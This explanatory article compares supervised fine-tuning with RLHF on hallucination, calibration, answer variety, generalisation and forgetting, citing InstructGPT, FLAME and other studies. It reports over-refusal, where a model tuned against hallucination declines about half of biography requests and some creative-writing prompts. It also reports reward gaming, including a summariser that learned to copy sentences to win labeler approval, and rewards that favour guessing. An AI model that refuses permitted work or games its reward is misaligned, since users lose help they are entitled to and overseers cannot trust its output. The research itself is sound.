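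| Training data | Entities: share of claims supported | Biographies: share of claims supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| UNIT<sub>cut</sub> | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

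Recall Rewrite reduced unsupported claims in biographies from about 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the supported ones, mainly because the model declined to write about half of the people. UNIT<sub>cut</sub> seems better for a general assistant because it removed nearly 3,000 unsupported claims and lost almost no supported ones.

FLAME's failure shows that training on a model's own answers isn't enough, because those answers already contain made-up claims. Rejection sampling may have a related weakness, even with a perfect fact-checker. If a model gets a fact right one time in ten, ten samples will include at least one right answer 65% of the time. Fine-tuning on that answer rewards a lucky guess, and the training data leaves out the wrong answers. Checking whether the model gives the right answer consistently would avoid this.

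In a more controlled test, Becker and colleagues kept the prompts and the 302 refusals in the training data fixed and varied the share of known facts in the other 1,777 demonstrations. With only known facts, 51.8% of the claims in biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% when half the facts were known and 39.1% when none were. The benefit appeared only when all the facts were known, so cleaning up part of a dataset may achieve little. The researchers could not control the number of claims per demonstration, which varied from 12.6 to 16.5.

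The model trained on known facts declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, and the half-and-half model declined 13, although both were trained on the same 302 refusals. Refusals seem to teach a model to recognize what it doesn't know only if the other demonstrations stay within what it does know. This matches the difference Kang and colleagues found between targeted and random "I don't know" labels.

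Alignment can also teach a model to refuse too often. On an instruction-following test with 541 prompts, the Recall Rewrite model refused 30, mostly requests for creative writing, which require almost no factual knowledge. On a test that mixes real and invented concepts, it refused 66.3% of the questions about invented concepts, compared with 43.9% after ordinary SFT, but a larger share of its refusals were mistaken.

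Even so, aligned SFT did about as well as a full post-training pipeline. Becker and colleagues applied Recall Rewrite to the open 7-billion-parameter base model OLMo 3 and compared the result with the official version, which had gone through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. On the varied entities, 82.7% of their model's claims were supported, compared with 78.5% for the official version. In biographies, their model did worse, with 47.3% supported compared with 51.8%. The two models were trained on different data, so the differences can't be attributed to the training method alone, but the result does undercut Goldberg's claim that truthful answers require reinforcement learning.

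Recall Rewrite needs ten test answers for every factual claim, plus a strong model to write the questions and judge the results. The researchers don't present it as ready for large datasets. Simpler versions are already in use. For example, Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta kept Llama 3's instruction data in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

### What raters don't know

Preference data also has a knowledge mismatch, because a labeler comparing two answers may be unable to check either. Schulman acknowledged this in the talk, saying that RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". He also pointed out that a reward model trained on rankings gives a poor signal of how much better one answer is than another, and the decision to abstain depends on that difference.

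The reward-model loss produces a larger score gap between two answers when labelers prefer one more consistently. If they prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 73% of the time, the gap is 1 point. For the policy to abstain below 80% confidence, "I don't know" must then score 4 points more than a wrong answer, so labelers must prefer it to the wrong answer 98% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, the threshold drops to 50%. If they usually prefer the wrong answer, because it sounds good and they can't see the mistake, the policy gets a higher expected score by answering, however unsure it is.

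*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this last case is common. Annotators often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn that preference, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance. DPO is subject to the same bias because it learns from the same comparisons. But the bias depends on what a lab tells its annotators, and OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT seem to have taught the model to hedge too much instead.

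In 2021, Gao anticipated both that reinforcement learning can correct what imitation gets wrong and that a model can game a learned reward. If the reward favors correct answers and penalizes errors, a model scores highest by acting on well-calibrated confidence. But the KL penalty is the same for a useful change as for an equally large harmful one. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, raising the probability of "I don't know" from 1% to 99% on a question incurs a penalty of about 0.09 points, and so does the same increase for a false answer.

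## Hallucination rates measured after each method

Schulman's argument implies that a model trained only on demonstrations should make more false statements from memory than one also trained with RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT work provided the first relevant figures. The SFT models made up the least information on tasks with a source text, but the RLHF models did better on questions about the world.

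### InstructGPT on tasks with a source text

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers to closed-domain prompts, compared with 41% for GPT-3. People usually quote this figure, which compares a model trained with both SFT and RLHF to a base model. A lab deciding whether to stop at SFT needs the SFT model's rate, which the paper shows only as a bar in a chart. OpenAI published numbers for all three kinds of model in its January 2022 announcement.

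| Result, combined across model sizes | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The announcement gives InstructGPT's hallucination rate as 17.2%, while the paper gives 21%, and neither document explains the difference. On either figure, InstructGPT hallucinated more than twice as often as the SFT models.

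The finished RLHF models hallucinated more than the SFT models in the chart, but this doesn't show that PPO caused the increase, because PPO started from different models. OpenAI trained the SFT models in the chart for 16 passes over the demonstrations. It started PPO from models trained for only two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and PPO-ptx then added more pretraining text. Some of InstructGPT's hallucinations may therefore be base-model behavior that two passes had not removed. OpenAI published no hallucination rate for the models PPO started from.

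The SFT models were also trained on a larger share of closed-domain prompts, which made up 27% of their training data and 19% of the reward model's. The demonstrations could be very plain. For the stuffed-zucchini recipe, the labeler listed nine ingredients without the amounts that InstructGPT invented.

Longer answers could explain some of the gap. Evaluators marked each answer yes or no for hallucination, so one invented detail counted as much as five. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by reporting both the share of answers that contain any false statement and the average share of statements that are false. If each statement independently has a 10% chance of being false, 19% of two-statement answers contain an error, compared with 65% of ten-statement answers. By the same arithmetic, InstructGPT's answers would need about 2.3 times as many statements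 as the SFT models' to explain the whole difference between 7.8% and 17.2%. This is possible, since PPO lengthened answers by that factor in one of Singhal and colleagues' experiments. But the InstructGPT paper tabulates the lengths of prompts and demonstrations, not of the answers evaluators read.

OpenAI prioritized helpfulness in training but truthfulness in the final evaluations, and this change probably mattered too. A shopping list with amounts looks more helpful than one without, so a labeler ranking answers for training might well put it higher, and the reward model would learn to prefer it. The evaluation guidelines treated it as a fault for an email reply to add "I can't make it this time, but am free next weekend" when the user never said so. Training may therefore have rewarded a kind of detail that evaluators were told to treat as a fault.

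This can't be the whole explanation, because labelers wrote the demonstrations under the same helpfulness rule. The rule more likely affected the rankings, where labelers compared answers that already contained invented details. A lab could remove the mismatch without changing the algorithm by giving both groups the same instructions.

### TruthfulQA reverses the order

On TruthfulQA, the SFT models scored slightly below GPT-3 in the announcement, and InstructGPT scored twice as high as SFT. This fits Schulman's argument.

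A fuller breakdown by Ouyang and colleagues shows where the difference comes from. Models trained to judge answers scored each one on whether it was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The table covers the 175-billion-parameter models, first with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt and then with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

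| Model | True | True and informative | True, with the cautious instruction | True and informative, with the cautious instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| PPO | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| PPO-ptx | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, almost all of the PPO model's true answers were informative, compared with just over half of the SFT model's. The cautious instruction cut the SFT model's false answers from 48.5% to 14.8%, but raised those of PPO-ptx, the version OpenAI called InstructGPT, from 28.8% to 39.0%. A company that cares mainly about avoiding false statements could reasonably have preferred the SFT model with that instruction, provided its users would accept a model that seldom gives useful answers.

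The automatic TruthfulQA metrics also overstated PPO's gains, as two of the benchmark's creators pointed out to Ouyang and colleagues, who thank them in their acknowledgements. In human ratings, the improvement over GPT-3 was significant but small.

The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size in those human ratings. The automatic scores suggest that the pretraining mix was responsible. At that size, plain PPO gave true answers to 54.6% of the questions with the ordinary prompt, PPO-ptx to 29.7% and GPT-3 to 31.2%. The two PPO versions used the same reward model and customer prompts, so comparing them comes close to isolating the mix's effect. In the largest model, the mix lowered the share of true answers by only about 4 points.

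### A summariser that stopped making things up by copying

OpenAI's 2019 summariser, trained with reinforcement learning alone, learned to copy nearly every sentence of its news summaries. It is an extreme case of a model becoming accurate in an unhelpful way. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) read 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted those that made only statements the source supported. They published the counts alongside the share of sentences that were new.

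| Model | New sentences, news | Accurate, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 91.7% | 6 of 30 | 96.3% | 6 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 2.5% | 29 of 30 | 29.0% | 26 of 30 |
| Supervised | 83.6% | 19 of 30 | 96.9% | 8 of 30 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 69.6% | 20 of 30 | 94.0% | 11 of 30 |

The copying model was far more accurate than the supervised one, which often swapped names or merged several sentences into a false one. But the copying model, unlike the supervised one, was never trained on the human-written reference summaries, so comparing the last two rows is a better test of what reinforcement learning adds to SFT. Over both datasets, accurate summaries rose from 27 of 60 to 31 of 60, a difference that chance could easily produce.

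Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that OpenAI told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but said nothing about copying, and because GPT-2 sometimes copied before any fine-tuning and was accurate when it did, the reward reinforced copying. The second is that labelers may have used copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy, since spotting a copied sentence takes much less time than checking a paraphrase. Only the second would explain why labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts, although the researchers found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

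The drop in inventions may not be an improvement, because a program that copies the first three sentences could achieve it without training. Labelers preferred that program's output to the trained model's for 60% of news articles and 55% of Reddit posts. The trained model was slightly more selective in what it copied. It copied the opening three words of 77.6% of news articles, but of only 1.4% of those that began with an uninformative label such as "Fully charged:". GPT-2 without fine-tuning also avoided such openings, so training with the reward model may have taught the model nothing beyond copying.

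Producing 29 accurate summaries out of 30 instead of 19 is a real gain for users who want reliable extracts, but the model avoided errors by not doing the task for users who want the article restated more briefly. A hallucination rate should be reported with a measure of usefulness, because a model can also lower the rate by refusing or saying very little.

The same study shows that the training data can affect accuracy even when the algorithm stays the same. In one version, labelers compared only GPT-2's original summaries. In another, they kept comparing new summaries as the policy changed. Both versions used 60,000 labels, but the first often produced inaccurate summaries of Reddit posts.

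### GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that RLHF can reduce the hallucination SFT causes, because RLHF doesn't force the model to imitate outside demonstrations. It cites GPT-4 as evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a large improvement on TruthfulQA after post-training, but OpenAI published no results for a version of GPT-4 that stopped at SFT, so the improvement can't be credited to RLHF alone.

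The same technical report contains a less favourable result on calibration. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exam questions and compared the probability it put on its answers with how often they were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

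Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. The error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests how this can happen. Suppose a calibrated base model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the reward model scores the first only 0.05 points higher (these numbers are invented). With InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02, the best policy multiplies the odds by $e^{0.05/0.02}$, or about 12, and gives the first answer a probability of 97%. That answer is still right only 70% of the time. The model's most likely answer hasn't changed, so its accuracy on an exam would not change.

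A model can become worse calibrated and still make fewer false statements. The worse calibration harms anyone who uses the model's token probabilities to decide which answers to check.

### Open models before and after tuning

*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) compares base models with tuned versions on 15 tasks. The faithfulness score averages results on tasks with a source text or explicit instructions, and the factuality score averages results on tasks that depend on world knowledge. The table gives the change in each score from the base model, on a scale of 0 to 100.

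| Tuned model | Preference training after SFT | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion parameters | Yes | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Vicuna (from Llama 2, 7 billion) | No | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion | Yes | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral Instruct, 7 billion | No | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Zephyr (from Mistral, 7 billion) | Yes, with DPO | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| OpenHermes (from Mistral, 7 billion) | No | +5.3 | +2.0 |
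| Falcon Instruct, 7 billion | No | +0.8 | −2.8 |

Hong and colleagues see a trade-off in which tuning makes models follow a given text more closely but doesn't reliably make them more accurate about the world. Faithfulness rose in five of the seven models and factuality in four, so the pattern is weak. The results show no sign of an advantage for preference training. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat share a base model, and Vicuna scored about 9 points higher on factuality. OpenHermes beat Zephyr on both faithfulness and factuality.

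These developers all used different data, so the table can't show that SFT is the better method. The scoring may also disadvantage chat models. Several tasks compare the output with a reference answer, so a wordy but correct reply can lose points, and on trivia questions "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues checked whole answers to 8,770 questions on biomedicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge. GPT-4 split each answer into factual statements and labelled them true, false or unknown. Its labels matched human ones 91.5% to 94.7% of the time, depending on the subject. Only statements labelled false counted as hallucinations, so an untraceable book title could go uncounted. This helps models whose inventions are hard to check.

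In this study, RLHF reduced hallucination clearly in biomedicine and general knowledge but only slightly in science. Overly complex instructions in the SFT data led to more hallucination. These results are the best support here for the survey's view, but the differences between subjects make it risky to expect the same benefit in a new field.

### Separating the algorithm, the reward and the data

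*FLAME* found that ordinary post-training often makes models produce more false statements, and looked for causes in both the SFT and RL stages. In a pilot experiment on biographies, a model became less factual after it was fine-tuned on answers that were more factual, written with the help of retrieved documents. The algorithm was still SFT, so the cause must lie in the answers, which contained facts the model hadn't learned.

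In the first stage of their remedy, Lin and colleagues choose training answers according to whether the prompt calls for facts. If it does, as in "Do you have any information about the Commodore 64?", the model trains on an answer from its own base model. If it doesn't, as in a question about how a child would feel after a fall, a human-written answer is safe. The second stage uses DPO with preferences based on both factual accuracy and helpfulness. But when Becker and colleagues tested the first idea in 2026, training on the base model's answers made their model slightly less factual.

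Jiang and colleagues list other changes to the reinforcement-learning stage. Some researchers build training data to teach a model to refuse questions outside its knowledge, or to give more robust answers to challenging follow-up questions. Others train it to report a confidence level, which they typically estimate by sampling several answers to the same question.

Few experiments change one ingredient at a time. The next table collects those that come closest.

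| Experiment | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, 2024 | Preference data | DPO or PPO | PPO 2.5 points less truthful on average, mostly because of one dataset |
| Kang and colleagues, 2024 | PPO | Reward model | True statements in biographies rose from 53% to 64% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, smallest model | Reward model and customer prompts | Pretraining text mixed into PPO | True answers on TruthfulQA fell from 54.6% to 29.7% |
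| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit posts | PPO and number of labels | Which summaries labelers compared | Summaries often inaccurate with comparisons of GPT-2's output only |
| Lin and colleagues, biographies | SFT | Source of the answers | More factual answers gave a less factual model |

Only the first row compares two algorithms on the same preference data, and those algorithms are DPO and PPO. None of these experiments trains one model with SFT and another with PPO on the same prompts and human judgments. To make that comparison, a team could sample answers from one SFT model, fine-tune a copy on the answers that a reward model scores highest, train another copy with PPO against the same reward model, and count false statements in answers of equal length.

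The evidence suggests that the reward and the data affect hallucination at least as much as the choice of algorithm. A lab worried about made-up facts should therefore focus first on what its demonstrations contain and what its raters reward. Adding PPO with an ordinary preference reward is risky, since it helped on TruthfulQA but may have hurt on closed-domain tasks.

### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to train models that reason at length before they answer, usually with rewards for correct results. In its own tests in April 2025, OpenAI found that this training could coincide with more hallucination. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the older reasoning model o1 hallucinated 16% of the time, its successor o3 33% and the smaller o4-mini 48%.

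OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong. It answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1. All three models were trained with reinforcement learning, so the increase does not show how that method compares with SFT. The increase fits the earlier point that rewarding correct answers without penalizing wrong ones encourages guessing, but OpenAI said it did not know the cause.

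*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) uses TruthfulQA and two other tests to compare six pairs of models, each matching a model trained to reason at length with one that was not. In two pairs, DeepSeek-V3 against R1 and a Qwen model against QwQ, the reasoning model had been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. In the other four, it had only been fine-tuned on reasoning written by R1. The finding in the title is therefore partly about SFT, and part of the problem may come from long reasoning itself. Most of the errors in a sample of 200 stemmed from incorrect reasoning steps. However, that sample came from HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise a hallucination in someone else's answer, so a wrong verdict there is not itself a hallucination.

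The study proposes improving the reinforcement learning reward to account for factual accuracy, rather than returning to SFT. OpenAI's later models show how much a change in behaviour can achieve without better recall. In September 2025, OpenAI compared o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns use the earlier scoring, which gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts points for a wrong one.

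| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −276 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −82 |

The newer model got slightly fewer questions right and made about a third as many errors, almost entirely because it declined to answer half the questions. Both are reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, so the method does not determine the error rate. OpenAI did not publish enough about their training to show whether the reward, the demonstrations or something else taught the newer model to abstain. The newer model still answered too often for a user who gives one point for a right answer and subtracts four for an error, because it would have scored below 0, the score for declining every question.

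## How the answers compare in quality, length and variety

Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the SFT model's 73.4% of the time. This is the relevant comparison for a lab that already has an SFT model, because it shows how much PPO adds. The best-known figure, 85%, is how often labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. GPT-3 had no instruction training, so that figure combines the effects of SFT and PPO.

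### What the win rates measure

Ouyang and colleagues compared their largest InstructGPT model with five others, all with 175 billion parameters.

| Opponent | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |

The reward model's formula converts these percentages into score gaps. A win rate of 85% corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 points, and 73.4% to about 1.0. If the gaps add up, SFT raised GPT-3's score by about 0.7 points, enough to win 67% of the time, and PPO added about 1.0 more. This split is only approximate. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3 with worked examples would narrowly beat the SFT model, but the researchers found SFT better.

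The paper gives the results for each size only in a bar chart, which compares every model with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The researchers describe the same ranking across sizes, with PPO first, followed by SFT, GPT-3 with worked examples, and GPT-3 alone. Even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model beat GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

PPO also kept its lead among labelers who had produced none of the training data, and they ranked the models much as the training labelers did. The results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse there.

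Neither check rules out the other explanations for PPO's lead. The PPO model had trained on far more customer prompts than the SFT model, and the paper doesn't report how long each model's answers were. So 73.4% is a good estimate of how often labelers preferred OpenAI's PPO model, but it's unclear how much the algorithm contributed to that preference.

### Benchmark losses and the pretraining mix

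PPO's alignment tax appeared in French-to-English translation, two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), and HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage.

The KL penalty did not prevent this, probably because it applies only to answers to the training prompts. Customers mostly asked for open-ended writing. A skill that such writing seldom uses can decline without adding much to the penalty. PPO-ptx adds a second term to the objective to protect those skills:

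$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

The first term is the usual reward minus the KL penalty. The second is the pretraining objective on text $z$ from GPT-3's training data, weighted by $\gamma$. For each small batch, the program adds the gradients of the two terms. The second gradient opposes updates that would improve the model's short stories but make it worse at predicting an encyclopedia article.

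Mixing pretraining updates into PPO reduced the performance losses on every dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues report that it barely changed which answers labelers preferred. Raising the KL coefficient instead lowered the reward significantly, and the scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. Computing the KL penalty against GPT-3 rather than the SFT model gave similar results.

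These losses matter to a lab that sells a general-purpose API, and it should include the extra pretraining updates when it compares the costs of PPO and SFT. A lab whose customers only want chat and drafting could ignore the losses.

### text-davinci-002 against text-davinci-003

OpenAI's customers could compare the two methods from November 2022, when OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with PPO. It had trained the existing text-davinci-002 with FeedME, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Scale tested both models, first on labeling 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral.

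With four labelled examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 classified 91.6% of reviews correctly and text-davinci-003 classified 87.2% correctly. The difference is 11 reviews, which could be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored "more than 30% higher" than text-davinci-002, and about as well as text-davinci-002 did with examples. This puts text-davinci-002's accuracy without examples at roughly 60% if Scale meant percentage points, or roughly 70% if it meant a relative increase.

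The results suggest that the SFT model could do the task but needed examples in the prompt to show what kind of answer to give. A developer who reuses one prompt many times can supply those examples and would have gained nothing from PPO on this task, but someone typing a question into a chat window won't supply them.

The newer model, text-davinci-003, was also better at verse. Both models were asked for a short rhyming poem in iambic pentameter about winter in New York. text-davinci-002 rhymed "descends" with "ends", then mostly stopped rhyming, and it did not follow the meter. text-davinci-003 wrote in couplets almost to the end and came closer to iambic pentameter.

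On 60 introductions to Wikipedia articles, text-davinci-003's summaries were about 65% longer than text-davinci-002's. When Scale asked for a single sentence, text-davinci-003 averaged 42 words and text-davinci-002 averaged 23. The extra words often carried information central to the article, but Scale called text-davinci-002 the safer choice where brevity matters. Singhal and colleagues found that length alone can win votes, so any preference for the longer summaries deserves some suspicion, though length can't explain text-davinci-003's better rhymes or more accurate labels.

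Scale had an interest in the outcome, since it supplied human feedback to OpenAI and ran the test on a product it was selling, but it did publish the result that favoured the older model. The larger problem is that text-davinci-003 may have had better data as well as PPO, since OpenAI said it generally used the best datasets available when it trained each model.

### Does RLHF make answers more alike?

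Text-davinci-002 is the best-known case of mode collapse, a loss of variety in a model's answers. OpenAI trained it with the supervised method FeedME, so the case is evidence about supervised training.

Supervised training can narrow a model's answers in two ways. First, the model can copy a lack of variety in its data. Some of FeedME's training answers came from earlier tuned models, and if those models gave one stock reply nine times in ten, a perfect imitator would too. Second, filtering can reduce variety without any reinforcement learning, even when the style that becomes rarer is sometimes excellent. Suppose a model uses two styles equally often, labelers give a 7 to 40% of answers in the first style and 10% in the second, and only answers rated 7 are kept. The first style then makes up 80% of the remaining answers. If a model trained on those answers writes the next set, a second round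 of filtering raises the first style's share to 94%.

Discussing the episode in 2023, Christiano called the loss of variety "clearly true and intentional". He thought almost all the odd behavior people had noticed emerged during supervised fine-tuning.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested the two stages separately. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. If $D$ is a measure of how varied a set of texts is, $O_i$ the 16 summaries of post $i$, and $o_i$ the first of them, the two quantities of interest are

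$$\text{per-input diversity} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-input diversity} = D(\{o_1, \dots, o_{500}\}).$$

The first falls when a model keeps giving the same summary of one post, and the second falls when its summaries of different posts sound alike, as they did in the gymnastics example.

PPO greatly reduced the diversity of answers to the same input on two measures, one based on distinct word sequences and the other on similarity of meaning. A third measure, based on contradictions between answers, showed no real difference. Diversity across different inputs fell only slightly. Picking the best of 16 SFT summaries with the same reward model did not reduce same-input diversity on the first two measures, so the reward model alone did not cause the drop.

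The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts some narrowing. With the study's coefficient of 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.1 turns an even split between two answers into 88 to 12. Raising the coefficient to 0.2 should reduce that to 62 to 38. But when Kirk and colleagues raised the coefficient, per-input diversity fell further, and so did performance. They don't explain why, and a lab should not count on a stronger penalty to restore variety.

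On instruction following, the paper found no meaningful difference in variety between the SFT and RLHF models. It suggests that its measures suit short texts and may be unreliable on the longer answers of RLHF models. Another possible reason is that the SFT model had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, so it was already imitating a PPO model.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also examines the training stages separately, and finds that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of token predictions and of whole outputs. PPO clearly reduced variety in Kirk and colleagues' summaries, but SFT on the wrong data can do the same, so mode collapse can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

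Variety among answers to the same prompt matters little to someone who asks for one summary and sees only one answer. It matters more in fiction and brainstorming, and in rejection sampling, where drawing 16 nearly identical answers is little better than drawing one.

### Requests unlike the training data

Users send requests that no labeler anticipated, so a lab also needs to know which method performs better on unfamiliar ones. Kirk and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as the judge and found that PPO beat SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Since PPO could be better overall without generalizing better, they also measured how far each model's score dropped from familiar to unfamiliar data.

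When the summarisers switched from Reddit posts to news articles, the performance of PPO and SFT fell by about the same amount. The drops were also about equal on a varied set of new instructions, though PPO's win rate in head-to-head comparisons with SFT rose by about 3.5 points. The only clear difference was on the hardest test, where each instruction contained several dependent steps and PPO's performance fell much less than SFT's.

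The study also tested leaving the SFT model unchanged, generating 16 answers to each prompt, and showing the user the one the reward model scored highest. This did better than PPO on summaries but worse on instructions. It avoids PPO training, but the lab has to generate 16 answers for every one it delivers.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found a much starker contrast by changing the rules of a task after training. In their card game, the model must combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". All the models started from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some SFT, and then received either more SFT or PPO.

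| Success under the new rules | Starting model | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text (per step) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images (per step) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More SFT made the model worse in all four cases. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is so large that the model could probably still work out directions. A model trained to write "northeast" may keep writing it even when the only valid answers are "left" and "right". That is still a failure to follow the instruction in the prompt, and a lab with a narrow set of demonstrations should expect failures like it.

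The table is weaker evidence about RLHF because a program checked the answers, so a wrong answer could not score well on style, and because PPO's gains in the card game were only 3 to 3.5 points. The researchers also found that PPO needed the initial SFT to make the model's output format stable enough for the reward to work.

Better data can close some of the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, treats the gap as a data problem and proposes filtering the SFT data. It notes that SFT on a stronger model's answers can match or beat reinforcement learning in some settings, especially for small models.

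### What each method makes a model forget

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that SFT makes a model forget more than reinforcement learning does, although InstructGPT's benchmark losses suggest that reinforcement learning also causes forgetting. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model maths, chemistry questions and tool use, each in separate runs with SFT and with GRPO. The GRPO runs rewarded only correct answers and had no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag and TruthfulQA.

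Models forget more when they are trained harder, whatever the method, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. The reinforcement-learning models kept nearly all their old skills, while the SFT models lost a good deal, especially when the new task was maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop on other tasks.

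The best predictor of forgetting was how far the tuned model had moved from the starting one, measured by KL divergence on the new task. In the language-model experiments, this distance accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small test with pictures of digits, it accounted for 96%, whichever method the researchers used.

That small test shows why the methods differ. A network had to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the picture, so for a picture of a 4, "4" and "0" were both correct. Suppose, for illustration, that the starting network gives "4" a probability of 39%, "0" 1%, and the odd digits the remaining 60%. Reinforcement learning rewards whichever correct answers the network already gives, which will mostly be "4". SFT trains the network to match its labels, so if those are "0", it has to move the network to an answer it almost never gave.

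There is an exact lower limit on the movement required. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers are correct, then for any policy $q$ that writes only correct answers,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}) + \ln\frac{1}{p},$$

where $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the policy that perfect filtered SFT would produce from the correct answers. The first term on the right is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi_{\text{new}}$. In the example, $p$ is 0.4, so the shortest move is 0.9 nats. Always answering "0" takes 4.6 nats for the same perfect score.

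SFT can also keep the model close to its starting point if it has the right data. For their digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the set of correct labels closest to the starting model's own outputs, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. When they trained an SFT model on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning model, it matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. They also found that reinforcement learning reduced forgetting because it trained on the model's own current answers, not because it penalised wrong ones, which contradicts a rival explanation published at about the same time.

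Filtered SFT trains the model toward $\pi_{\text{new}}$, so even without PPO, fine-tuning a model on its own best answers should cause less forgetting than fine-tuning it on answers written by people.

These results are consistent with InstructGPT's losses. In the maths runs, a policy that always answers correctly can earn no more reward, whereas a learned preference score can keep rising and move the policy further from its starting point. But the law doesn't fully describe RLHF, because it implies that a stronger KL penalty should have restored InstructGPT's reading comprehension, which it did only partly.

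### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. He described RLHF as approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT affected the industry about as much as $10 billion of investment in AI would have. Christiano replied that SFT on good dialogues would have had much the same effect as ChatGPT.

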